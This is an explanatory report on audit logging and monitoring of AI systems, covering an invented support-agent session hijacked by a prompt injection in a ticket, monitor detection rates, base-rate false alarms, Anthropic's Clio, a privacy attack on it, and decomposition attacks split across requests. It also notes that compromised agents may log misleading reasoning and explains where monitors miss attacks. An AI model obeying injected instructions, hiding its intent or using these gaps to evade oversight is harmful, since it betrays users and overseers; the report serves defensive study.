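# Audit logging of AI systems to detect policy violations and new attacks over time

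## What audit logs record and how they can show a policy violation

An organisation keeps an audit log so that it can later establish who did what in a computer system. NIST's *audit log*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the log as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations in a given period. A companion entry, NIST's *audit trail*, defines a trail more strictly, as a record good enough for someone to reconstruct the sequence of events that led to a particular operation.

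Companies that provide AI models keep logs of what people ask and what the models answer. Organisations that deploy the models do the same, especially where they run agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database or a mail program. Both search their logs for policy violations, meaning any use of an AI system, or action by it, that breaks the provider's usage rules, the deploying organisation's rules or the limits of the assigned task. A violation need not be an attack. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) already counted misuse of privileges by authorised users as a source of incidents, and noted that many incidents are innocent, such as when a user mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong machine. Providers and deployers also hope to find attack methods that nobody has described yet, which is harder because they cannot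 say in advance what they are looking for.

Nearly everyone recorded in such a log has done nothing wrong, but the log can still harm them. It can expose their private information, lead them to censor themselves, get them disciplined at work, or be used later for another purpose. The amount of logging needed for detection is therefore a practical question, and it depends a good deal on the kind of violation to be detected.

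### One agent session as a log

Published lists of what an AI audit log should contain agree on most fields. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends recording a timestamp, agent and session identifiers, the type of operation, the reason for the decision and the outcome. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of corporate security, adds the model version and the user's input. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, adds the authorisation decision: whether the system allowed the call, which rule matched and whether anyone approved it.

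The invented session below uses those fields. A session is one continuous conversation with an AI system or one run of an agent. A shop employee asks a support agent for a summary of complaints. The shop's rules let the agent read tickets and the customer database, and send mail, including to customers.

| Entry and time | Actor | Model version | Input | Tool call | Authorisation decision | Result |
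|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 09:02:11 | Employee 118 | none | "Summarise this week's complaints and mail the summary to Dana" | none | Signed in | Session opens |
| 2, 09:02:14 | Support agent | M 3.1 | The employee's request | Search tickets, this week | Allowed, rule 4 (read tickets) | 41 tickets |
| 3, 09:02:20 | Support agent | M 3.1 | List of tickets | Open ticket 8817 | Allowed, rule 4 | Complaint text; its last line tells the reader to send the customer list to an outside address |
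| 4, 09:02:31 | Support agent | M 3.1 | Text of ticket 8817 | Export customer list | Allowed, rule 9 (read customer database) | File with 2,310 rows |
| 5, 09:02:40 | Support agent | M 3.1 | The 41 tickets | Send mail to Dana with summary | Allowed, rule 12 (send mail) | Sent |
| 6, 09:02:44 | Support agent | M 3.1 | Customer file | Send mail to outside address with file | Allowed, rule 12 | Sent |
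| 7, 09:02:47 | Support agent | M 3.1 | Results of entries 5 and 6 | none | none | "Dana has the summary" |

The customer list left the company at entry 6. Every call passed its check because each check looked at a single call, and each call was of a kind the agent was allowed to make. The cause is in entry 3. An outsider had written an instruction into a ticket, and the agent treated it as part of its task. This attack is known as prompt injection. The employee sees only the last message and has no reason to suspect anything. An error log of this session would be empty, because no entry records a refusal or an error. AWS lists logging only errors as a common mistake.

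The ordered sequence of messages, tool calls and results is called the agent trajectory. Some guidance recommends including the agent's reasoning too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record even the plans that an agent considered and rejected. Recorded reasoning can give auditors a lead, but it is weak proof. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) point out in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning to hide its intent.

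### Content and metadata

Content is the text of prompts, outputs and tool results. Metadata is everything else in the log, such as the account, the time, the model, the network address and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The arguments of a tool call, such as the recipient and body of an email, count as content because the model wrote them.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own activity, has drafted conventions for recording agent runs and tool calls. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's identity and version, the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered and the token counts. Messages are recorded only if the operator opts in. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats tool calls the same way. The ordinary record includes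 the tool's name and a call number, while arguments and results are optional. The stated reasons are that such text is sensitive and often large.

Under those defaults, the log of the session in the table would show only tool names and times. An investigator would see a customer export and, thirteen seconds later, an email, but not where the email went. The log could look the same if the employee had asked the agent to export the list and send it to Dana, so this metadata can raise suspicion but can't confirm or rule out a violation.

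Some approaches fall between recording everything and recording nothing. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the log. AWS recommends removing personal data before storage, because every later reading of it becomes a data-protection problem. That protects the 2,310 customers, but it could also hide evidence from the investigator. A filter that strips email addresses would remove the outside address from entry 6, which is the detail that reveals the violation.

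Metadata can be sensitive too. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its abuse-monitoring logs can hold both the text of a conversation and metadata, which includes labels from the company's classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). A reader can learn a lot about a person just from a label marking their conversation as being about self-harm.

### Who holds the log

No single party is likely to have a complete record of the session. The model provider has the request, the ticket text and the tool calls the model wrote, because these passed through the model. It would normally lack the authorisation decisions, which the shop's own software made, and it may see employee 118's requests only as traffic from the shop's account. OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for API use by default and keeps them for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some customers and for legal duties.

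The deploying organisation, here the shop, knows who its employees are and what they may do. It can log its own tools and permissions, and it may also get records from the provider. For example, OpenAI's Compliance Platform lets business and university customers bring logs and metadata from their ChatGPT workspace into their own security tools. One such tool is a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which NIST describes as importing logs from many sources and correlating the events in them.

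If an outside firm runs the mail system, it has its own record of entries 5 and 6 but doesn't know what the employee asked for. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. OpenAI warns that data sent to an MCP server falls under that server's retention policy. A shop could therefore find, when it investigates, that the three records cover different periods.

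The *2026 Singapore Consensus* makes developers responsible for building the logging, and deployers for configuring it for their own setting and protecting it against alteration. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that passes work between them) must keep the records coherent across companies. This last duty looks like the hardest. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists the links showing which data led to which action among the fields that take the most resources to record and search at scale.

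### One event, a sequence or many accounts

Entry 6 alone would show a violation if the shop forbade its agent to send mail to anyone outside. But this agent has to answer customers, so outside mail is ordinary. A reviewer can see the breach only by reading entry 6 together with entry 4, and entry 1 makes it clear by showing that nobody asked for the list.

Zhang and colleagues' monitor uses both single-event and sequence rules. A single-event rule checks the type of action an agent is about to take and any telltale patterns in its arguments. A sequence rule fires only when earlier records in the same trajectory also match, for instance when sensitive data has entered the agent's context and an outbound transfer follows, or when a colleague's request comes just before a destructive command. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a study of how to check stored trajectories, similarly separates policies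 that forbid one action from policies that compare actions with the user's request or add up amounts across several actions. For example, six refunds of 90 euros in one day each respect a cap of 100 euros per refund, but together they break a daily cap of 500 euros, which no single log entry shows.

Some violations span several sessions. Suppose the outsider planted the same line in tickets at forty companies. Each company's log would contain one odd session, perhaps unexplained, but a provider that serves all forty would receive the same line repeatedly. A user might also divide a forbidden task among several accounts so that each part looks harmless. Detecting this requires records that link the accounts and are kept long enough for all the parts to be in the log at once. Logging events one at a time and keeping them briefly is enough to detect the first kind of breach, but it will rarely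 reveal one spread across sessions.

### Three ways of searching

The oldest method is a list of rules for known patterns. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calls this signature detection, in which someone decides in advance what behaviour is undesirable and the software looks for traces of it. Rules run fast and take little compute, and a reader can check why one fired. But they miss attacks that nobody has written down, and the list needs frequent updating. Rules that describe a consequence, such as customer data leaving the company, partly solve this because they can catch a new attack with that consequence, which a rule listing the wording of known injections would miss.

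Software can also learn a baseline of normal activity for each user or agent and flag departures from it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests comparing the order of an agent's tool calls, the distribution of their arguments and the resources the agent touches. If the support agent has never exported the whole customer list before, entry 4 stands out, even if no one has heard of prompt injection. Axelsson says this method could find novel attacks, but that it needs a lot of computing and that an attacker might slowly teach the system to treat his activity as normal. Unusual activity is also a poor indicator of a policy violation. An employee who starts a new job will look anomalous for weeks, and the software will miss a new attack that resembles everyday work.

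The newest method is to give a language model the record and ask whether anything harmful happened. The model can compare what the agent did with what the user wanted, as entry 6 requires. It needs no prior example of the technique, but the record must include content. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of detectors on agents that exceed their task, a language-model judge caught 95.4% of the violating runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Fixed pattern rules caught 86% and wrongly flagged 78%.

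So learned baselines and language models can both find a new attack in principle, and fixed rules mostly can't. But the evidence for the language model is weaker than its scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on replayed workplace tasks that it had not seen during tuning, and it caught 81.5% of unsafe runs when it read every action. These tasks came from a familiar benchmark, however, so they were only mildly new. The result also depended on preparation. In a cheaper version, where rules choose which actions the model reads, the detection rate was 37.0% with a generic prompt and a minimal starting rule. It rose to 72.8% after the same language model revised both using past failures. Some of the remaining misses occurred because the log recorded the number of the button the agent clicked but not its label, so the rules could not tell what the click did.

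Reading everything also takes a lot of compute. The full audit used about 47,800 tokens per run, so a million runs would take about 48 billion. *Write Once, Check Many* notes that existing monitors read a whole trajectory to answer one fixed question, so each new policy may require reading every trajectory again. It proposes having a model condense each trajectory once into a short ledger of facts, then checking later rules against the ledger. The model writes the ledger without access to those rules, so it may leave out facts needed to check them.

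### Why rare violations produce mostly false alarms

The same arithmetic limits all of these methods, and it involves three quantities. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are violations. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent sessions that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are violations, which is the rate at which a person reviewing the flags finds real ones.

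This example assumes, for round numbers, that 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are violations, a base rate of 0.01%. A detector that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 sessions will flag 90 violations and 9,999 innocent sessions. Its precision is 90 divided by 10,089, or 0.9%. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag will work for about 840 hours, including 833 hours on sessions with no violation.

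In general, with base rate *p*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half of the flags to be real, the detector can raise only 90 false ones among the 999,900 innocent sessions, or about one in 11,000. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, a factor of about 111.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
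|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Catching more violations barely improves precision. A detector that found all 100, still with a 1% false-positive rate, would have a precision of 1.0%. Axelsson made the same point about ordinary computer networks, using a hypothetical small installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. He doubted that people would tolerate a much smaller share of real alarms, citing studies of power stations and paper mills which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

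Test scores for AI monitors are easy to misread for this reason. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, 81 of 149 runs were unsafe, and when violations are that common, even a false-positive rate of 11.8% has little effect on precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) accounts for this by reporting precision at an assumed base rate of 8%, and two of the models it tested still fell below 50%. At a base rate of 8.1%, *StepShield* reports a precision of about 60% for its language-model judge and about 9% for its pattern rules, which is hardly better than picking runs at random. With the same detection and false-positive rates, the judge would flag 95 violations and about 56,000 innocent sessions in the million sessions above, reducing its precision to 0.17%.

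Models with the same summary score can have very different false-positive rates. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated company for testing whether language models can spot employees who misuse their access, two models both scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of violations caught. One had a false-positive rate of 2.1% on the baseline measure and escalated three people, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and escalated forty-one.

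In practice, operators respond to too many false flags by raising the threshold for review. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a mental-health app whose operators had a language model look for signs of suicide risk or self-harm in 20,000 real conversations. At first, psychologists reviewed any session that the model had flagged in at least one of four passes and the app's own classifier had not. This produced more false flags than they could keep reviewing, so in the next batch a session needed flags in three of the four passes. A stricter threshold reduces false flags but can miss real cases, which is one reason organisations with many logs often prefer two-stage review, where a filter that uses little compute selects logs for a more careful reading.

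It is also hard to know whether a detector is good enough. Zhang and colleagues tested their tuned monitor on three sets of 40, 33 and 68 safe runs and got false-positive rates of 7.5%, 24.2% and 5.9%, respectively. Samples of that size are too small to measure a rate of 0.009%. For the opposite error, missed cases, the mental-health researchers used the rule that if a random sample of *n* contains no error, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Their sample of 600 conversations gives a bound of 0.5%. By the same rule, a provider would need about 33,000 innocent sessions without one false flag to show a false-positive rate below 0.009%, and somebody would have to read those sessions to know that they were innocent.

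## How Anthropic's Clio finds unknown patterns in conversations

Fixed rules and trained classifiers look for kinds of misuse that somebody has already described. To notice a new kind, a provider has to start from the conversations themselves, but people send AI assistants millions of messages a day, far more than staff could read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system called Clio for this purpose. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system groups conversations by content, titles each group and shows the titles to analysts. An analyst may then spot a suspicious group without having known to search for it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) renames the system Anthropic Insights, but outside researchers mostly still call it Clio.

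### From conversations to titled groups

The analyst first picks a set of conversations, usually a random sample of Claude traffic, which can be filtered to one subject. A small model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what language it is in and what the user wanted. Tamkin and colleagues call the answers facets. Some facets, like the number of turns, can be computed without a model.

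Software then turns one facet, typically the short summary of the user's request, into a vector (a long list of numbers). Requests with similar meanings get similar vectors. Clio groups the vectors by k-means clustering. It places *k* points among them, assigns each vector to its nearest point, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst sets *k*, which can be many thousands. Because this method needs no labels or examples, it can find patterns the analyst didn't know about. However, it also puts every conversation into a group, even if the conversation doesn't fit well in any of them.

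A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a description. It then groups the clusters under progressively broader headings, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen top-level headings. In one example that Tamkin and colleagues give from WildChat, a public collection of chats, a user asked why his crew in the game Roblox should play ranked matches when the top crews are online. Clio filed this under "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", and at the top level under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". The top heading reveals almost nothing about the conversation, so someone looking for misuse has to work near the bottom of the hierarchy.

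Reading everything this way was cheap even in 2024. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for the small model to read them. They assumed an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation, so agent logs would cost far more, since auditing one run can take tens of thousands of tokens.

### How Anthropic tested accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Claude wrote 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On another 19,488 conversations, covering 18 topics such as illegal drug manufacture, it was right 84% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to write or handle such material and partly to overlap between the topics.

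These scores are better evidence that Clio can sort conversations into known topics than that it can discover new ones, because the testers gave it the correct list of topics for the last step. When Clio had to write its own headings, most were sensible. But it put a good share of the questions about geopolitics under a heading about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology, which an analyst worried about political manipulation would probably never open.

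Staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations by hand and found that 96% were accurate. The inaccurate summaries usually left out some of the requests in long conversations that covered several topics. They tended to keep the more harmful requests, which is useful for safety monitoring.

The privacy measures follow the same stages:

- The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to omit private information.
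- Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
- The model that writes the titles and descriptions has instructions to omit private information as well.
- Another model reads the finished text and removes clusters that still contain something private.

Private information here includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. The checking model grades text from 1 to 5. A grade of 3, which is enough to pass, means the text could apply to a few thousand people.

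In a test on 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information by this standard. After the summary step, the figure was about 1.5%. No cluster description got a grade below 4. The grader was a model, though it judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. The test measured accidental leaks and did not include deliberate attempts to extract information.

### What Clio found for safety

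Anthropic drops some of these privacy measures when it uses Clio to search for violations. Safety runs have no minimum cluster size and no final check of the text, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. The privacy test therefore doesn't cover the runs that lead to enforcement. Anthropic's customer help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, says that employees get no access to raw conversations and that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. That is consistent with the aggregate studies of usage, but it can't be true of runs meant to find offenders.

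The safety runs found patterns that a search of single conversations would have missed. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. In another cluster, accounts all used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. In a third case, heavy traffic from several accounts turned out to come from people reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations used formats that would have evaded a search for matching text.

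Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected unforeseen uses of Claude. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and it used Clio to cluster a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. Its Trust and Safety team used the results to adjust safety measures and to act against some accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations about politics and voting, and Clio clustered them. Much of the activity was harmless, such as explaining the political system. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. Tamkin and colleagues report no new kind of attack from the election runs.

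A model gave each conversation in a random sample of 500,000 a concern score from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's existing classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and where they disagreed, either the model or the classifiers were probably wrong.

The classifiers flagged too many conversations in clusters about résumés, security-related programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They flagged too few when users asked for translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused the requests that the classifiers missed. The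 comparison assumes that the model's concern score is correct. That score tracked human ratings well in a check of 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84), but the model and the classifiers could both miss the same new attack, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

It is hard to judge from these cases how well Clio detects abuse overall, because Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters proved innocent or how many accounts Anthropic removed. The number of innocent clusters matters because violations are rare, so false alarms could outnumber real detections. Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone.

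### Violations too rare to form a cluster

Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is no use for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". In aggregate runs, the minimum cluster size removes such cases, and it can also remove violations that occur repeatedly. In 2026, three outside research groups each used Clio to study roughly 250,000 conversations. At a base rate of 0.01%, a sample of that size contains about 25 violations. If the minimum were 50 conversations, Clio would leave all 25 out of its results, even if they used the same method.

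Safety runs without a minimum cluster size help only up to a point, because k-means still assigns an unusual conversation to its nearest cluster, where it gets a title that describes its neighbours. Filtering the conversations first helps more, because violations then make up a larger share of what Clio sorts. Anthropic did this with computer use and the elections, but filtering requires some idea of where to look.

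Clio's sample leaves out some conversations. The results published by Tamkin and colleagues exclude business customers. Safety investigations cover some API traffic but exclude certain trusted organisations with zero-retention contracts. If an outsider planted the same instruction in the support tickets of forty companies, Clio might group the resulting sessions, provided enough of those companies were in the data. It would almost certainly miss an instruction planted in only one company's tickets.

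The wording of the questions can also produce false reports of violations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial. The instructions for writing cluster descriptions add to the problem by slightly favouring clusters that clearly describe harm. Anthropic advises allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. In an aggregate study nobody reads the conversations behind a cluster, so a misleading title is hard to catch. The outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there still gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

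### An attack on the privacy measures

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether an attacker could extract private facts from Clio. They built a local copy and ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations, adding one of 100 invented medical chats each time. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the patient's disease by planting conversations in the data and reading the finished cluster descriptions.

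The results depended on the models used in the copy. With the Qwen family of open models, the attacker gave a confident answer for 65% of patients and was right about 98% of the time. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the prompts, the attacker answered for only 17% but was right every time. Larger datasets gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of patients exposed with Claude models fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 2% among 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues left the final automated check out of these runs. They tested it separately and found that it missed major leaks.

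Anthropic commissioned its own test in 2026. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks with the clusters from the outside studies and couldn't identify any user, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description echoed the project's own wording. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will also hide more rare behaviour.

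The Imperial team assumed in its threat model that planting conversations is impractical. Anthropic argues that an attacker wouldn't know the sampling period in advance, and that the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, might know enough about a study to try, and that malicious users already send conversations in great numbers. The two sides' results are compatible because they tested different attackers. For now, the number of conversations an attacker would need, possibly millions, probably protects users better than the instructions to the models do, but nobody has calculated how much protection it gives.

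### What a formal guarantee costs

Ted, in *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy blog, had expected a company with Anthropic's money and expertise to use a provable standard of privacy. The usual one is differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change what a system publishes. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, and let *M* be the system that produces the summaries, with some randomness in it. *M* is differentially private if, for every possible set of outputs *E*,

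Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The parameter ε limits how much adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of the published summaries. When ε is small, a reader can learn very little about any one conversation from them. The term δ is a small allowance for exceeding the limit. Unlike Clio's privacy measures, the limit doesn't depend on a model following its instructions, and it holds whatever an attacker knows.

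*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built at Google that meets this standard. It clusters conversations much as Clio does, but adds random noise when it places the cluster centres. It also adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that then look too small. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and gives the model that writes the title only the most frequent keywords, without any of the conversations.

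To measure how much information Urania loses, Liu and colleagues ran a simplified version of Clio on the same public chats and checked how many of Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. The table gives the sum of the ε values they report for each step, including the one for building the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Largest change in probability allowed (*e*^ε) | Topics covered |
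|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | About 24 million times | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | About 1.2 million times | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | About 3,000 times | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | About 150 times | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest of the four private settings to about 300 at the strictest. The third column gives worst cases, and actual leakage is likely to be far smaller, but the privacy guarantee is very weak at the settings that keep most of the topics. In a simple test at an even looser setting, a detector for whether one sensitive conversation was in the data scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. The conversations weren't designed to break either system, so the small gap is weak evidence of how their privacy compares. Kairouz co-wrote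 both *Urania* and *CLIOPATRA*, so the strongest published criticism of Clio comes partly from a developer of the alternative.

Urania's titles can also be very inaccurate. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the chat under Russian language support, but Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because its keyword list had no word for Russian. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), which applies Urania to Google users' requests for images, cites evaluators who preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones. Those evaluators, from Liu and colleagues' tests, were language models. They preferred Urania's version 62 to 70% of the time, yet when they scored summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers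 would be quicker to notice the lost detail.

Differential privacy itself is a bigger problem for detection than poor titles. It guarantees that a single conversation hardly affects the output, so a single violation can't show up there. A new attack that many people use might still form a cluster, but the title could only describe it in words from the list. The guarantee applies to each conversation rather than a user's whole history, and it weakens with each additional conversation the user has in the data. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, compares five algorithms that offer strict guarantees and calls Urania a differentially private version of Clio. Urania could replace Clio for studies of how people use AI if coarse topics are enough, but it's a poor fit for enforcement because staff have to trace a cluster back to the accounts in it.

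### Turning a new attack into a detector

Clio can reveal new jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety measures) even with all its privacy measures on. In the 2026 studies, some clusters described how users had got around Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic withheld those details from the outside researchers. It routinely passes aggregated data about violations to its own Safeguards team.

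A cluster title doesn't contain enough information to build a detector, though. *Rapid Response* (2024), an early study of how to defend against new jailbreaks, starts with a few examples of an attack. A model generates many variations on them, a step called proliferation, and developers use the enlarged set to retrain a guard, a separate classifier that screens what users send. On the study's benchmark, this made attacks succeed much less often, including kinds of attack that weren't in the examples. The system also refused somewhat more harmless requests. This increase is described in the study as modest, but when nearly all requests are innocent, even a modest increase affects many more ordinary users than attackers.

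The same idea can work on agent logs, as Zhang and colleagues found when a language model revised their cheaper monitor using past failures. In both cases someone has to notice the failures first, and *Rapid Response* lists real-time detection of jailbreaks among the problems that need more research. Clio is slower than real-time detection. For example, the comparison with Anthropic's classifiers used two weeks of conversations.

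Because of this delay, a provider needs to keep the text of conversations until a cluster has grown large enough for someone to notice it, which could take weeks if the attack spreads slowly. Metadata and cluster descriptions aren't enough, because the provider needs examples of the attack in the attacker's own words. Once the detector exists, the provider can also run it over older conversations to find out who used the attack before anyone had noticed, but only as far back as the text has been kept.

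## Experiments on detecting harmful work split across many requests

In August 2026 Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of misuse that is visible only across conversations. In her example, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, each conversation looks like ordinary research on its own, but together they may indicate an attempted cyber attack.

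At the time, OpenAI could not make that connection for customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which it keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its safety systems judged each of these customers' interactions individually. A tool like Clio might not help either, because the user's conversations could fall into different clusters, each full of similar requests from innocent people.

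In a decomposition attack, a user splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. Several experiments have tested whether a monitor can recognise the task from the sequence of requests. They give some idea of how much history a provider needs to keep, though nearly all use simulated attackers.

### Why checks on single requests fail

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, simulated an attacker using a small open model that had no safeguards but lacked the knowledge to do the task alone. The small model broke the task into harmless-looking questions, sent them to a stronger, safer model, and assembled the answers. The tasks were 50 multiple-choice biology questions, filtered from 4,800 candidates, which safe models refused and weak models got wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly because it refused nearly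 all of them. The attacker answered 50.6% correctly by splitting the questions into pieces, compared with 18.7% for the best ordinary jailbreak.

The researchers then tested whether a classifier could tell pieces of refused questions from pieces of questions on similar subjects that models readily answer. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, scored 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreaks, and these scores rose to 0.76 and 0.89 after further training on a fifth of the data. Providers have to avoid flagging working biologists, and this test is closer to that problem than to picking the pieces out of everyday traffic about recipes and spreadsheets, which would be easier.

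People may also split a task without meaning to evade anything. Brown and colleagues mention a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

### Adding up weak evidence

A detector that is only slightly better than guessing on one request can still be useful over many. Suppose it flags 10% of a misuser's requests and 1% of an ordinary user's. An account with a single flag probably still belongs to an ordinary user, because ordinary users vastly outnumber misusers. But misusers' requests are flagged ten times as often, so a provider can learn more by adding up the evidence across each account's requests.

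The standard method adds the logarithms of these ratios. A flag adds ln(0.10/0.01) = ln(10) = 2.30. A request without a flag is slightly more typical of an ordinary user, so it adds ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.095. On average a misuser gains

0.10 × 2.30 − 0.90 × 0.095 = 0.144

per request, while an ordinary user loses about 0.071.

The provider investigates when the total reaches ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, which means the record of flags is a million times more probable if the user is a misuser than if they are an ordinary user. At 0.144 per request, a misuser typically reaches this threshold after about 96 requests. About half of such misusers would be above it at that point, and some of the others would need many more requests.

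The threshold also limits false alarms. Without the logarithms, the total is a product that starts at 1. Each flagged request multiplies it by 10, and each unflagged request multiplies it by 0.909. For an ordinary user the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1, so the product doesn't grow on average. If more than one ordinary user in a million reached 1,000,000, those users alone would raise the average above 1. An ordinary user's chance of ever crossing the threshold is therefore at most one in a million, however long they keep the account. This is Ville's inequality. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a test that uses the same principle to check a model's answer after each step as the model produces it.

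Averaging the scores instead of adding them doesn't work, according to Corll (2026) in *Peak + Accumulation*, because a conversation with twenty mildly suspicious turns has the same average as a conversation consisting of one such turn. Corll proposes a formula for firewalls that sit between an application and a model and must work without calling a second model. It starts with the score of the most suspicious turn and adds to it based on the share of turns that look suspicious and the variety of suspicious wording. If four turns each score 0.5, their average is below the blocking threshold of 0.7, but the formula gives the conversation a score of 0.95.

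The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and wrongly flagged 1.20% of 10,066 innocent ones. It measures the share of suspicious turns rather than their number, so it isn't a true running total, and twenty such turns score no higher than four. Most of the attack conversations were assembled from phrases typical of jailbreaks. The formula caught no attacks in two other datasets, where the attackers used innocuous language.

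This limit applies to every method that adds up scores, because the total reflects only what the detector found in each request. The detector might flag none of the questions in Houze's example, and each would then lower the user's total by 0.095.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that requests are independent, that the provider knows both flag rates, and that the misuser has one account. Real requests are not independent. Six flags in a row are enough to reach 13.8 from zero. If requests were independent, an ordinary user would draw six flags in about one in a trillion sequences of six requests. But a novelist who rewrites the same poisoning scene six times may well draw six flags, because whatever triggered the first flag is still in the text.

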